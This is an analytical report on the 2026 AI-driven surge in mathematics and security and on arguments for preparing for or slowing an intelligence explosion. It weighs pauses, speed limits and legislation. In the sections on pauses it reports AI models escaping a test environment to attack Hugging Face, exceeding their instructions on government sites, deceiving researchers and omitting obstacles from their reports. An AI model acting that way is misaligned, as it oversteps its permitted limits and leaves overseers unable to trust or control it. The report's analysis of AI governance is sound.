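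Aaronson's test was to imagine sending the news of the past few weeks back twenty years and ask whether his younger self would have agreed that it looked like the beginning of an AI singularity. In 2006, sceptical computer scientists used to say they would start to worry when AI systems broke out of containment or solved the most famous problems in mathematics, and both had since happened.

The test stops people from changing their standard every time AI meets it. But it is only evidence that the expected warning signs have appeared. The sceptics of 2006 thought such signs would come before a runaway process, and the process itself needs separate evidence.

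Aaronson wrote about the subject again on 25 November, after another run of AI proofs. He said the past week had looked and felt very much as he had always imagined "the beginning of an AI singularity" would. He hoped the singularity would be limited to the part of the world that involves hard mathematical problems (Aaronson, 2026, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*). A singularity in one field makes little sense if the term means infinite growth, but it fits the practical definition, which people can apply to one field at a time. His worries about careers also fit that definition.

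### Where machine checking kept pace

Mathematics changed the most. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17.4 million lines of code, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). Mathematicians normally check a proof by reading it, which can take months, but this one was far too long to check that way. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 20 months to finish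 it.

Computers checked the proof in under 48 hours, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*. It was written in Lean, a language that lets a program test whether every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. People still have to make sure that the final theorem, and the definitions it uses, express the original conjecture. That work hardly grows with the length of the proof, because the theorem is equally short whether the proof has a thousand lines or 17 million. More computers can handle the rest of the checking.

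Lean does not yet cover everything. On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found in *On mass-produced math* that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate, which left over 200 for people to check themselves. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues considered this normal for mathematics at this level. By late November, certificates had become routine for the biggest results. When Anthropic and OpenAI proved a famous conjecture about the limits of computation on the same day, both proofs came with Lean code. According to Aaronson (2026) in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, this established their correctness well beyond what a journal would demand.

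### Understanding the proofs

A certificate shows that a theorem is true but does not explain why. In November, Aaronson thought mathematicians might need years to understand the new solutions. In September, he had doubted that anyone had yet read and understood OpenAI's 166-page solution to a Millennium Prize problem about fluid flow.

Results were also going out of date before people could absorb them. Engineers constantly use the Fourier transform to break signals into their frequencies, and the standard way to compute it had stood since the 1960s. On 6 October, OpenAI published a slightly faster method. Seven weeks later, the company published a much better bound and a proof that no method of the same general type could improve on it significantly.

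Even important work attracted little notice. In November, Yupan Liu used AI to help prove a result about quantum computers. Aaronson thought that as recently as 2025 it would have been among the year's best in its field, but now he had to remind himself that it had happened.

Two cases suggest that understanding can partly catch up. Within a week, Anthropic had used Claude to cut the Riemann proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196*. Another group used AI to find a faster way to link all the points in a network at the lowest total cost, a problem that had been open for decades. AI supplied the main ideas, and the three researchers then verified, simplified and clarified them. Such work is slower than generating proofs, but it gives other people something they can learn from.

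The mathematics profession will take longer to adapt. Two days after the October release, the mathematician Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), "Mathematics as a research discipline will have to undergo a massive transformation". Universities still train mathematicians largely to prove new theorems, and award degrees and jobs largely on that basis. Changing that means changing courses and hiring rules, which proof checkers can't speed up.

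### Where people fell behind

Programming is a mixed case. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share the firm later reversed did not rise. This suggests that checking more or less kept up, although a constant share of twice as many changes still means twice as many reversals. Reversals also capture only the mistakes that somebody noticed.

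Not all of the extra code reached users. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), and downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before (2.8 times the activity for 1.3 times the releases). People still have to decide what to build, fit the pieces together and persuade someone to use the result, and these tasks look like the bottlenecks economists describe.

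In computer security, defenders were struggling. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate had risen about eightfold or more. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. Reports are an imperfect measure, because a single weakness can expose many companies at once and organisations may discover old breaches late. Even so, a regulator staffed for 200 cases a month has a serious backlog if it gets 800 in half a month.

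Machine checking helps less here than in mathematics. A mathematician can state exactly what a proof must establish, but no company can list every way its staff, suppliers and old software might let an intruder in. Even after someone finds a weakness and writes a fix, thousands of organisations have to install it, and attackers can still exploit the weakness in any that haven't.

AI has spread unevenly. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Census Bureau surveys in which a quarter of US businesses use AI, compared with over 60% of computing and publishing firms. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of employees used it at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. The share is higher for employees than for businesses, probably because large firms employ more people and some workers use AI that their employer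 hasn't adopted.

Low adoption does not prove that people have fallen behind. A plumbing business may have looked at AI and found little use for it, or it may be waiting until it can cope with the new tool, as Hanson would expect.

### Verdicts on the two periods

The table applies each definition to the industrial revolution and to 2026. Several verdicts for 2026 depend on topics covered earlier, including economic growth, the automation of AI research and the revisions forecasters made in November.

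| Definition | Industrial revolution, about 1760–1918 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential growth | Yes, after about 1800. British output grew by about 2% a year for a century. | Only over short stretches. The doubling time for the length of task that AI can do fell from seven months to less than four. |
| Finite-time singularity | Possibly, for a time. World growth accelerated until 1913, roughly as a hyperbolic curve requires, then slowed. | No sign of one. The US economy grew at a familiar rate, and the date in the famous population formula passed with growth far below the curve. |
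| Intelligence explosion | No. People designed each generation of machines, and markets and bureaucracies worked through people. | Not yet. AI was speeding up AI research, but people still did or closely guided most of it, and the best estimates put the loop below the point where it sustains itself. |
| Prediction horizon | Partly. Extrapolating coal output worked for about 20 years and failed badly over 50. | Unproven. Forecasters made large revisions within three months, but mostly in the same direction, which a shared bias would also explain. |
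| Practical definition | Yes, in factories and towns. Effective factory inspection took about 60 years, and wages lagged output for about as long. | Yes, in some fields. Computers kept up with checking the largest proofs, but mathematicians fell behind in understanding them, and many organisations fell behind in defending their computers. |

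## The argument for preparing in advance

No intelligence explosion had begun by late 2026, so people who expect one may still have time to prepare. The fullest argument for using that time comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse, writing for the research organisation Forethought. It has four premises:

1. Once AI can do the work of human researchers, it will probably compress a century of technological progress into about a decade.
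2. That decade will bring many important decisions in quick succession, and some will be hard to reverse.
3. People and institutions will not deliberate ten times as fast as before.
4. Some of the preparation cannot wait for more capable AI to do it.

They conclude that people should start some of this preparation now. They claim that people would struggle to keep up with such a decade, not that it would be worse than ordinary progress. They expect an intelligence explosion to bring about the singularity under this report's practical definition.

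### The last century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that everything people discovered and invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived by 1935. In their scenario, physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. Astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The Cuban missile crisis, which lasted 13 days in 1962, is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a course "quite different and filled with far more risks".

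If everything sped up equally, including human thought, the same events would simply happen sooner. The danger comes from speeding up technology alone. In a second version of the thought experiment, the century still takes a hundred years, but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day, about a tenth of an ordinary waking day.

Institutions also keep to timetables. In 2020, advisers to the US drug regulator met to consider Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a rule requiring 15 days' public notice may have caused the delay, though the rule could explain only about half of the wait.

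The hypothetical legislature from an earlier section can decide about 2.7 matters a year. If a century's worth of matters arrived in ten years, it would decide a tenth of them by the end of the decade, and the remaining 240 or so would take another 90 years.

### How fast research effort could grow

In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the cost of running an AI model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power for running models was growing about 2.5 times a year. Together, these trends let companies run 25 times as many copies each year, an increase of 2,400%. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, so MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI's growth as 600 times faster. Measured by doubling time, AI's growth is roughly 80 times as fast, because AI research effort doubles about every two and a half months and human effort about every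 18 years.

This growth adds little to total research while AI's share is small. If AI does 1% of the world's research, a 25-fold increase raises the total by 24%. If it does half, the same increase multiplies the total by 13. The forecast therefore starts from parity, the point at which AI's research effort equals that of all human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought parity likely within twenty years and possible well within ten.

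A century of progress in a decade takes far more than ten times the usual research effort. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work, so MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that the rate of progress rises with research effort to the power of 0.75. Making progress ten times as fast then takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times the effort. Ideas also get harder to find, and at ten times the speed they get harder ten times as fast. Effort must therefore keep growing by 40% a year instead of 4%. Over ten years, the total increase is

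21.5 × 1.4^10 ≈ 620 times

They compare this with two scenarios for the decade after parity. AI research effort grows 25-fold a year in the aggressive scenario and fivefold a year in the conservative one. Fivefold growth multiplies research effort by ten million over the decade and produces more than 300 years of progress. The conservative scenario does not include a self-sustaining loop in AI research, so the forecast does not require returns to research above 1.

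The conservative scenario is less cautious than it sounds. It assumes that algorithms become 10,000 times as efficient while the computing power for training stays constant, but past algorithms may have improved partly because computing power grew. Without any gain from algorithms, extra chips for running models would multiply research effort by only 1,000. That is more than 620 but less than the 10,000 that MacAskill and Moorhouse use to allow for possible delays from physical experiments and equipment.

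Their allowance for experiments is a guess, and they expect the fastest progress in fields that need few of them, such as mathematics. They reply that overall progress is an average, so it could still amount to a century's worth if some fields advanced far enough while others stood still. This defends the figure but makes it less relevant to hard decisions. The wave of mathematical results in 2026 upset a profession, but governments did not have to deal with decades' worth of new weapons and treaties as a result.

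MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast already looks cautious on timing. They extrapolated that AI could automate many month-long tasks within three to six years, which means 2028 at the earliest. By November 2026, the best models could complete tasks that take people about a working week. If task length keeps doubling at the most recent rate, they would reach month-long tasks in mid-2027, at least on METR's tests.

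### Grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a "grand challenge" if how people handle it greatly affects how well the future goes. Their list includes AI systems taking control from people, new weapons such as engineered pathogens and insect-sized drones, extreme concentration of power, and technology that lets a regime make its values permanent. It also covers the possible rights of AI systems, claims to resources in space, competition that rewards recklessness, and damage to people's ability to reason together. The list also includes sharing the new wealth widely and, as a last category, developments that nobody has thought of.

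Concentration of power is one challenge that might come early. A dictator today depends on soldiers, police officers and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. If machines did those jobs and obeyed one person, that check would disappear. An elected leader could use them to stay in office, or someone at the company that built them could hide instructions in their software. None of this needs superintelligence, because the machines would have willing human helpers. Nobody could later ask a wiser AI to restore the balance, since the people who had seized power would control it.

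Rules against such a seizure are easier to agree on before anyone knows who would gain from breaking them. For example, the United States and China could each promise to share power if it reached superintelligence first. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. But the deal would be hard to enforce, because the side that has to keep its promise may by then be strong enough to break it. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that making a similar promise credible would be very difficult.

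Space is different because its rules may be set well before the challenge arrives, which would probably be late. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so a country that built industry in space first could eventually dwarf every other economy without attacking anyone. The last significant international agreement on space has lasted nearly 60 years, and in 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new ones by around 2027. Diplomats thinking only about asteroid mining could therefore set a precedent for much larger uses of space.

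One solution is to write a treaty rule that takes effect only when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. The rule would impose little burden if the space economy never grew that large. A treaty could not physically stop a country with an overwhelming lead, but a clear violation might persuade other countries to act while they still could. This would help only if the lead developed slowly enough for them to respond.

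### The case for slow change

In 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a different view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which they consider transformative. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. They expect the last two steps to take decades, even if invention became very fast.

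Their main historical example is electricity, which did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines and change how they hired and trained workers. Safety concerns can cause further delays. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but this took over two decades because mistakes on real roads can kill people.

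Recent evidence supports both sides. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, coding assistants became widespread among programmers within one to four years of release, but medical systems that match human diagnosis in research settings often need another three to five years before hospitals use them widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the main counterargument, that advanced AI might learn on the job and solve the problems that delay its own adoption. If so, data on earlier technologies would be a poor guide. The forum post *AI is not normal technology* adds that gradual early effects do not show that AI is like past technologies.

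Slow adoption would spread many decisions over a longer period, but it offers little protection from other people's AI. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) says that risks, like benefits, arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it. Yet the OpenAI models that broke into another company's systems in July 2026 had escaped from a test environment. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, so their argument does not address the automated armies that worry MacAskill and Moorhouse.

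Narayanan and Kapoor make a testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. This matters to their case because AI is easier to control if people using ordinary tools remain just as capable. By mid-2026, AI systems had roughly caught up with skilled forecasters on two sets of questions, so the prediction still held, but a meaningful AI lead would disprove it.

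They advise building resilience, the capacity to limit harm from shocks that nobody can predict exactly. They favour measures that help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology, such as early warning systems and more technical expertise in government. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put more emphasis on reform. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and want institutions to change rather than simply hold AI back. For instance, if clinical trials delay new medicines, they want to study how to make trials faster.

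The two camps therefore disagree much more about the speed of change than about whether to prepare. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want governments to hire more experts and want defenders to get better tools. The camps differ most clearly on the distant future. Narayanan and Kapoor see little use in planning beyond the next stage of AI, just as there would have been little use in trying to predict computers at the start of the industrial revolution. On that view, nobody needs to draft rules for other star systems yet.

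### Whether later AI could do the work

People who do expect superintelligence have a different reason to delay most preparation. They argue that only alignment needs work now. A misaligned superintelligence, whose goals conflict with what people want, would take over, and no other preparation would matter. People could ask an aligned one to solve the remaining problems.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, searching for new drugs by hand today will soon look like wasted effort. They think nanotechnology and methods of reshaping people's preferences can mostly wait too, although a few people should become experts in them. The table lists their criteria for starting early.

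| Reason to start early | Example |
|---|---|
| The challenge arrives before AI can handle it | People use moderately capable AI to seize power |
| The opportunity to act will close | AI researchers can refuse to work for reckless companies only while those companies need them |
| The work takes years even with AI's help | Countries negotiate a treaty, or officials learn a new subject |
| Early work affects how people use later AI | A government changes rules that stop its staff from using the best models |

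The last row answers the objection most directly. Superintelligent advice is useless to a minister who is not allowed to use it or does not trust it, and harmful if the AI simply flatters her. Someone also has to decide who gets access. If only a few company leaders have it, other people may be unable to hold them accountable.

Even so, waiting can be sensible long before superintelligence exists. Suppose that a policy study takes one person four years without AI, and that better AI doubles the speed of the work every year. Someone who starts today works at normal speed in the first year, twice normal speed in the second and four times normal speed in the third, so she finishes in two years and three months. If she waits a year, she finishes only three months later and spends a third less time working. But if the resulting law then needs two years to get through parliament, and AI cannot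 shorten that, the law also passes three months later.

The premise that some work cannot wait is strong for elections, treaties and training because they depend on people's schedules. It is weaker for research and drafting, where an early start is worth the extra labour mainly when a few months could determine whether a safeguard is ready.

### Plans that turn out to be wrong

People who prepare early may also prepare for the wrong problem. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's social effects are harder to predict than its abilities. They cite Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of 2026, which was remarkably accurate about the technology, but he later conceded that its predictions about society had mostly pointed in the wrong direction. The rise of AI companions surprised most observers, and the election manipulation that many expected had not happened by 2025.

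This is a good reason to avoid detailed plans, but some early rules do last. Nobody in 1925 could have written a treaty on nuclear weapons, but that June diplomats in Geneva agreed to ban the use of biological weapons, which had barely been developed. The ban was worth having and is still in force, but it was not sufficient. Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used biological weapons in China, and governments had to add another treaty in 1972 because the ban did not cover making or storing the weapons.

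MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly prefer measures that improve many kinds of decisions, along with specific ones that make sense in many possible futures. They also suggest agreeing in advance on a sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Otherwise, each small advance might seem too modest to justify a response. By August 2026, AI was completing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision. This is not quite the same measure, but it suggests that such a sign could appear before governments have agreed how to respond.

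They add that much of the preparation would waste little if the explosion never comes. This is true of training officials or adding a conditional clause to a treaty, but not of every proposal. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that restricting powerful AI to a few organisations would concentrate power and create single points of failure. Expensive or risky measures therefore need stronger evidence.

### Hard and soft takeoff

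The value of preparing depends on how long the transition takes. In a talk on the singularity, Vinge (2005) distinguished a soft takeoff from a hard one. A soft takeoff would last years, and people might disagree about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff might last less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. He said it could follow from an innocent experiment or come at the chaotic end of an arms race. He compared its onset to an avalanche or an earthquake, and thought it might be beyond any rational planning.

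An intelligence explosion that took one hundred hours, or about four days, would be over in less time than the notice the US drug regulator must give before a meeting. A plan to watch for signs and respond would fail, and only safeguards already in place could help, such as secure computers and machines that shut down safely. Someone who believes in a hard takeoff should therefore put much more effort into safeguards that work without any further decision, even though nobody can test them on the real event.

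A soft takeoff leaves time to correct mistakes. A government can pass an imperfect law, see what happens and amend it. The compressed century that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe is soft by Vinge's standard, but still fast for an institution. At ten times the usual pace, 15 years of technological change would happen while an institution took 18 months to make a decision. People could correct some mistakes, but they would have to begin before they had much evidence, and they could not undo a successful seizure of power.

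Vinge hoped to make a soft takeoff more likely by using technology to amplify human intelligence. He thought this could help researchers keep up with the transition, even if it did not slow the transition down. He also expected the internet to let very large numbers of people follow events and give advice. His friend Mike Gannis objected that people have dangerous evolved instincts that machines designed from scratch might lack. Vinge took the objection seriously and suggested keeping the research public and sharing its benefits widely.

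The practical definition, which requires no takeoff, leads to different advice. In the earlier example, doubling the legislature's capacity was enough to clear its backlog. In the compressed century, doubling capacity from the start would only reduce the number of undecided matters after ten years from 240 to 213. More capacity works well for a moderate backlog, but under a tenfold acceleration legislators would also have to make the few irreversible decisions first or find a way to make the others arrive more slowly.

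## Slowing the pace of change

Legislators who cannot decide faster may want new problems to arrive more slowly. For AI, people have proposed pausing development, limiting how fast capabilities may grow, requiring approval before release, and slowing dangerous technologies more than protective ones.

### Pauses, speed limits and approval

A pause stops some activity, usually the training of more capable models, for a fixed time or until developers meet a condition. A speed limit allows training to continue but caps the rate of improvement. Suppose that the length of tasks AI can do keeps doubling every 3.6 months, and that some danger appears when AI can do tasks 100 times as long as today's.

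| Rule | Time until the danger appears | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 24 months | none |
| One-year pause, then the old pace | 36 months | 12 months |
| Doubling no faster than every 7 months | 47 months | 23 months |

The pause gains 12 months no matter how far away the danger is, while the speed limit gains more time when the danger is further away. If the danger were only two doublings away, the speed limit would gain about seven months, so the pause would be better.

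Approval before release works like the licensing of medicines. A regulator tests a developer's model and may refuse permission to sell it. This protects the public from a dangerous product, but the developer can still use an unapproved model to build the next one. Since an intelligence explosion would take place inside AI companies, a rule about releases would hardly slow it. Such a rule also would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack happened during internal tests in which OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards, as the company explains in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

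### Protective technology first

Bostrom proposed a more selective approach in 2002, called differential technological development. It means holding back dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten human survival, and speeding up those that protect people. The order in which technologies arrive can matter even if all of them arrive eventually. For example, a vaccine protects many more people if it is ready before an epidemic than after it.

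Suppose a new kind of attack is 12 months away and the defence against it is 18 months away, which leaves people exposed for six months. Delaying the attack by six months closes the gap, and so does finishing the defence six months sooner. But if everything slows to half speed, the attack arrives after 24 months and the defence after 36, so the exposure doubles to a year. A general slowdown of AI therefore helps only with defences that don't slow down along with it. If the defence depends on people replacing old equipment, it still takes 18 months and is ready six months before the attack.

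The same technology can often be used for both attack and defence. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model can, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Defenders need to find these flaws as much as attackers do. Developers can still control who gets such technology first. OpenAI wants defenders to have these tools before they become widely available, and describes the present as a "defender's window" that may soon close. The plan depends on defenders installing the fixes in time, which many organisations fail to do.

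### Vinge's argument that bans are futile

Vinge thought that no government could prevent the singularity. In his 1993 paper he wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. Vinge gave the argument in a few sentences, which come to this:

1. Every advance in automation gives whoever has it an economic, military or even artistic advantage.
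2. The advantage is so great that someone will pursue it despite any law or custom.
3. A ban therefore only ensures that someone else gets the advance first.
4. If superhuman intelligence is possible, a series of such advances leads to it.
5. Therefore, if it is possible, someone will build it.

The first premise is usually true, but it is false for a system its owner cannot control. Vinge expected competition to favour dangerous machines anyway, because he thought rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable. He was only partly right, because few customers want an assistant that ignores their instructions.

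The third step leaves out time. Even if someone else gets the technology first, they may get it ten years later, when the defences are ready. The argument is therefore much stronger against permanent prevention than against delay. Vinge accepted that people have "the freedom to establish initial conditions", though he warned that the right nudge might be hard to identify.

The second premise is a claim about behaviour, so we can test it against past cases. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and other scientists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied. At a conference at Asilomar, California, the following February, they agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules. They had used the time to sort experiments by risk, and they planned to use weakened bacteria that could not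 survive outside a laboratory. By 1982, American regulators had approved insulin made by genetically engineered bacteria. The delay worked, but conditions were easy because few laboratories could do the research and waiting a few months did them little harm.

Restraint on human cloning has lasted much longer. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned the cloning of people. Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human since, although Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018. But a cloned baby would give no army or company much of an advantage, so the bans are weak evidence that countries would hold back technologies that offer one.

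Weapons are a harder test of restraint. Nuclear weapons bring an enormous military advantage, yet only nine countries have them, eight decades after the first test. This is partly because allies offer security guarantees and the plants that make the fuel are hard to hide. By contrast, the Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme, which could operate in laboratories that looked ordinary. In these cases, restraint held where breaking it brought little advantage or was easy to detect. The advantage from AI is large, so a lasting agreement would depend on detecting violations.

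### What inspectors could verify

Large AI data centres are hard to hide because they need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. Finding them is much easier than telling from outside whether their chips are being used to answer customers' questions, train a new model or run AI systems that do AI research. A limit on self-improving AI depends on telling these uses apart.

Limiting the pace of AI development also requires a way to measure it. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that there are not yet metrics for recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) or loss of control, nor a system of certified assessors. Creating all of this would take years. If a government set a limit using today's benchmarks, a company could comply by training less on the tested skills while other skills improved.

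In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposes putting outside evaluators inside each company, with the same kind of access as employees. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. They could see what the company's chips are doing, but outsiders would still depend on what the company let the evaluators publish, as they did when Anthropic made redactions to METR's October assessment. Nobody has yet set up anything comparable between rival governments, and Amodei accepts that checking their compliance would be difficult.

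### OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's policy

OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models twice in three months. The first pause followed the Hugging Face attack in July. The second came on 25 September, hours after the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). OpenAI said it expected to pause again in future and would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a condition that only OpenAI can judge.

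The pauses covered training, not the use of finished models. OpenAI released its results on 372 open mathematical problems eleven days after the second pause began.

On 28 September the company also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence at completing tasks against its unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had also tried to deceive the company's researchers.

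About seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. Holding back GPT-6.1 kept a model with known faults away from customers, but seven weeks were not enough to produce a successor that was better in every respect.

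Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pausing if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and critics cited that decision in November when they called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

By September, Amodei was calling for the whole industry to slow down. He said this was because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and because within 6 to 12 months, a more capable version of the group of agents that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports. But the only step Anthropic took alone was to admit evaluators. Amodei wanted companies to coordinate on limiting progress,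 though he called parts of that coordination "legally challenging". Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, so the companies would probably need a government's help.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still considered a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. The February policy change and the September call for joint limits are consistent if a company believes that stopping alone achieves little. They also suit a company that would keep its lead if everyone slowed down together.

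### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (summarised by Digg in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research*, 2026).

The companies replied on 5 December in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). They did not announce a pause. While testing unreleased models, researchers at both companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. These weaknesses do not affect the US government's newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. The companies had reported the findings to the government, restricted access to them and decided not to publish their methods. They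 were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

Their argument for continuing is close to Vinge's. Other laboratories could make the same discoveries, so stopping would deprive defenders of warning without stopping attackers. This is persuasive for searching for weaknesses, because the flaws exist whether or not anyone looks for them. It is weaker for making models ever better at finding them, because that also means a less careful group will have such a model sooner. Both companies have a commercial interest in improving the models.

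The response is a good example of differential development. The companies are keeping the attack secret while helping to speed up adoption of the existing defence. But the defence cannot protect encrypted messages that someone has already recorded. That person could decrypt them once the attack became known, however quickly the messages' owners changed systems.

### Bills and calls for agreement

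The SAFE AI Act, proposed by members of Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, and would put evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). At the latest pace, the length of tasks AI can do would double five times by then, a 32-fold increase. A rival proposal, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing advanced models.

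Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits. Deciding which systems to ban is difficult. Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover systems already in use. In November, Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, which fits the danger better but needs metrics that do not yet exist.

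President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China, according to Condon. A law limiting AI progress would therefore require him to change his mind or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. In the same week, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information about AI dangers, which is useful but does not slow AI progress.

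In November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A week later, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" under which humans would always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The proposal covers human oversight and independent checks but sets no limit on how fast capabilities may grow.

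| Measure | Legal status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra | A company decision, which OpenAI could reverse |
| Anthropic's commitments to pause | Company policy, dropped in February |
| The NSA's request on cryptography | Reported as a request, not an order |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft, not law |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September but not passed. It expires when the present Congress ends in January 2027. |
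| Guterres's global framework | A call for negotiations, which binds nobody |
| Burnham's Manchester Compact | A proposal for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Agreements by that group are normally political rather than legally binding. |

### What a delay gains and costs

The main benefit of a delay is time to adapt. The legislature with a backlog of eight matters could clear two or three in a year if no new ones arrived. In practice some would still arrive, because businesses would keep finding new uses for existing AI.

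Supporters of AI most often object that slowing it down would delay its benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Suppose such cures would prevent 20 million deaths a year, and slowing AI for a year would delay them all by a year. A catastrophe that killed everyone would cause about 8.3 billion deaths, so the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it lowered the chance of such a catastrophe by more than about a quarter of a percentage point. That is a small reduction to someone who considers the risk serious. But if nobody used the extra time, the delay would not lower the risk at all, and the 20 million people would still die.

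A second drawback is losing ground to rivals. If the leading developer is six months ahead and stops alone for a year, its rival catches up halfway through and is six months ahead by the end. The world's most capable AI arrives only six months later than it otherwise would, and a different company or country controls it. The delay would be somewhat longer if the rival had relied on copying the leader. Coordination avoids most of this problem, but only among participants and only if each can tell that the others are complying.

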